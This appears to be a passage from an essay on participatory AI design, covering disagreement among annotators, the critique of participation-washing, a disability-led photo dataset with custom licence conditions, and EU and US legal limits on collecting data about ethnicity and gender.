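People from similar backgrounds also disagree. In the European group, one participant thought an article contained far too much detail about a killing. Another, a researcher, partly agreed but had found the details of stalking and threats useful as evidence of long-term abuse. The group concluded that "sensationalism" covered the tone of a report but not the amount of detail, and that the scheme needed to cover both. Annotators hired from the affected community therefore still need clear definitions.

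The effect on a fairness test could be large. A panel in Brussels might add "North African" to a list, and a company might then hire annotators elsewhere to label 100 photographs of people who would call themselves North African. If the annotators recognise only 30 of them, the test will measure how well a system works for those 30, who may be the people who look most stereotypical. Samira, whom one annotator might label Hispanic and another White, would not be among them. The panel could catch this by checking a small trial batch before the full job.

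### Participation-washing and the case for limited participation

Sloane and colleagues' charge of participation-washing, made in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), is partly about who benefits. Kim and colleagues summarise the argument as being that designers gain at the participants' expense while appearing to have their consent. Birhane and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), also worry that designers often gain the most from participation and give up little power.

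Kim and colleagues' interviews offer some support for this. All five researchers reported academic success from projects built on their personal contacts, but three said their partner organisations were not using the resulting algorithms after the researchers had moved on. Some partners gained in other ways, such as funding or better methods of collecting data.

Volunteers shared their knowledge with World Wide Dishes without pay, and technology companies can use the open dataset to find and fix weaknesses in their products. The organisers worried that telling Africans to take part or be left out of AI pressured them unfairly. However, contributors changed the questions and the consent process, several ambassadors were also organisers and authors, and the organisers told volunteers in advance what the work would involve.

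The main reply to the critics is that people can improve a decision without controlling it. A participant who explains what "crimen pasional" means in Spanish prevents a mistake even if someone else has the final say. Gao and colleagues also question whether more participation is always better. Reading about murdered women is distressing, and of the roughly 45 people at the separate Spanish and English workshops, 28 chose to continue labelling. Many of the others would have left sooner if the project had required everyone to take part in everything.

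The same team decided not to ask participants how much to pay them for labelling at home, because it thought university budgets and payment rules left participants too little influence over the answer. This avoided a sham consultation but gave participants no say over the terms of their work. The organisers could have explained the budget and asked participants to choose between two affordable options, such as a flat fee and pay that rose with the number of articles labelled.

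Consulting people for an afternoon may improve a list of labels, but it becomes participation-washing if the developer then claims that the community chose the list. Readers can judge whether that claim is true only if they know what participants could change. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) proposes that every record of a participatory AI project identify the decisions people influenced and explain how their views affected the result.

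Mushkani's public atlas of 131 projects is good evidence that communities can lead such projects, but it can't show how often they do. It lists 39 as led by communities and only six as public consultations, whereas Delgado and colleagues found that most participation gave people little influence. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and he relied on public documents, which may exaggerate that influence.

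### Disability organisations choose the data and the licence

Three disability organisations had much more control over a dataset of photographs for AI. AI image generators often portray disabled people badly, so researchers, most of them at Microsoft, paid the organisations, which represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments, to create better examples. Each organisation assembled 400 annotated photographs that showed its members as they wished to be seen. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) reports that one project lead in each organisation made all the final decisions about the dataset's structure and content.

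The leads then wrote the terms on which other people could use the photographs. After an interview and a group lesson on copyright, each spent an hour writing a licence with a researcher's help. They could start from CC0, which lets anyone do anything with the images, or CC BY-SA, which requires users to give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. All three chose CC BY-SA and added their own conditions.

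| Organisation | Some of the added conditions |
|---|---|
| Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments | No altering of images; no surveillance or pornography |
| Second organisation | No surveillance, discriminatory profiling or attempts to identify the people pictured |
| Organisation for people with dwarfism | No use by the media, for-profit companies, or the drug and entertainment industries |

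Outsiders might not have thought of all these conditions. The dwarfism organisation banned the use of the photographs in medical research, which many people would consider an obviously good use, because companies had repeatedly asked for its material to market treatments and it did not want to present its members as people who needed to be altered. It objected to entertainment uses because circus and wrestling acts had long mocked people with dwarfism.

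Some members may disagree with the person who decides for them. When the dwarfism organisation expressed support for Black Lives Matter, some members objected publicly, and the organisation put some people on probation after complaints. Its project lead also said that long-standing members have more influence and that places on the conference committee depend on personal connections. Another of the organisations usually uses large WhatsApp groups to ask members for consent to share their data. This is open and convenient, but a reluctant member may find it harder to refuse in front of the group.

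The licences could be misread and would be difficult to enforce. CC BY-SA normally allows people to adapt material and use it commercially, which conflicts with some of the added conditions, so a developer who noticed only the standard licence's name could break the organisation's rules by accident. The organisations also have little money to look for misuse or take anyone to court. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions", and the researchers could not promise that anyone would enforce them. Choksi and colleagues did not track how people later used the photographs.

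The organisations chose the photographs and wrote many of the rules, but from the beginning they had less say over whether strangers could download the images, because the researchers had asked them to publish the finished datasets openly. One lead explored whether people could be required to ask permission before using the images, which open publication makes difficult.

### Legal limits on what people can be asked

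In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats information about racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation as sensitive. Organisations may not use it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Gender is not in this category, but developers still need a legal basis for collecting it. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. They must follow strict safeguards.

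A panel in Brussels could therefore ask volunteers about their ethnicity with their explicit consent. A company would probably find it much harder to have workers guess its users' race from photographs, as Airbnb does in the United States. European law also makes it harder for a community to manage data collectively. Choksi and colleagues point out that people cannot give a trustee acting for the group their rights to have data erased or moved.

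In January 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to recognise only two sexes and to stop requesting gender identity on their forms. Consultation cannot override the order, so a form that follows it will offer only male and female as choices for sex, even if everyone the agency consulted wanted a third. The order does not prevent a private company such as Meta from asking people whether they are transgender, but it reduces the federal data that developers could use to test systems for trans and non-binary people.
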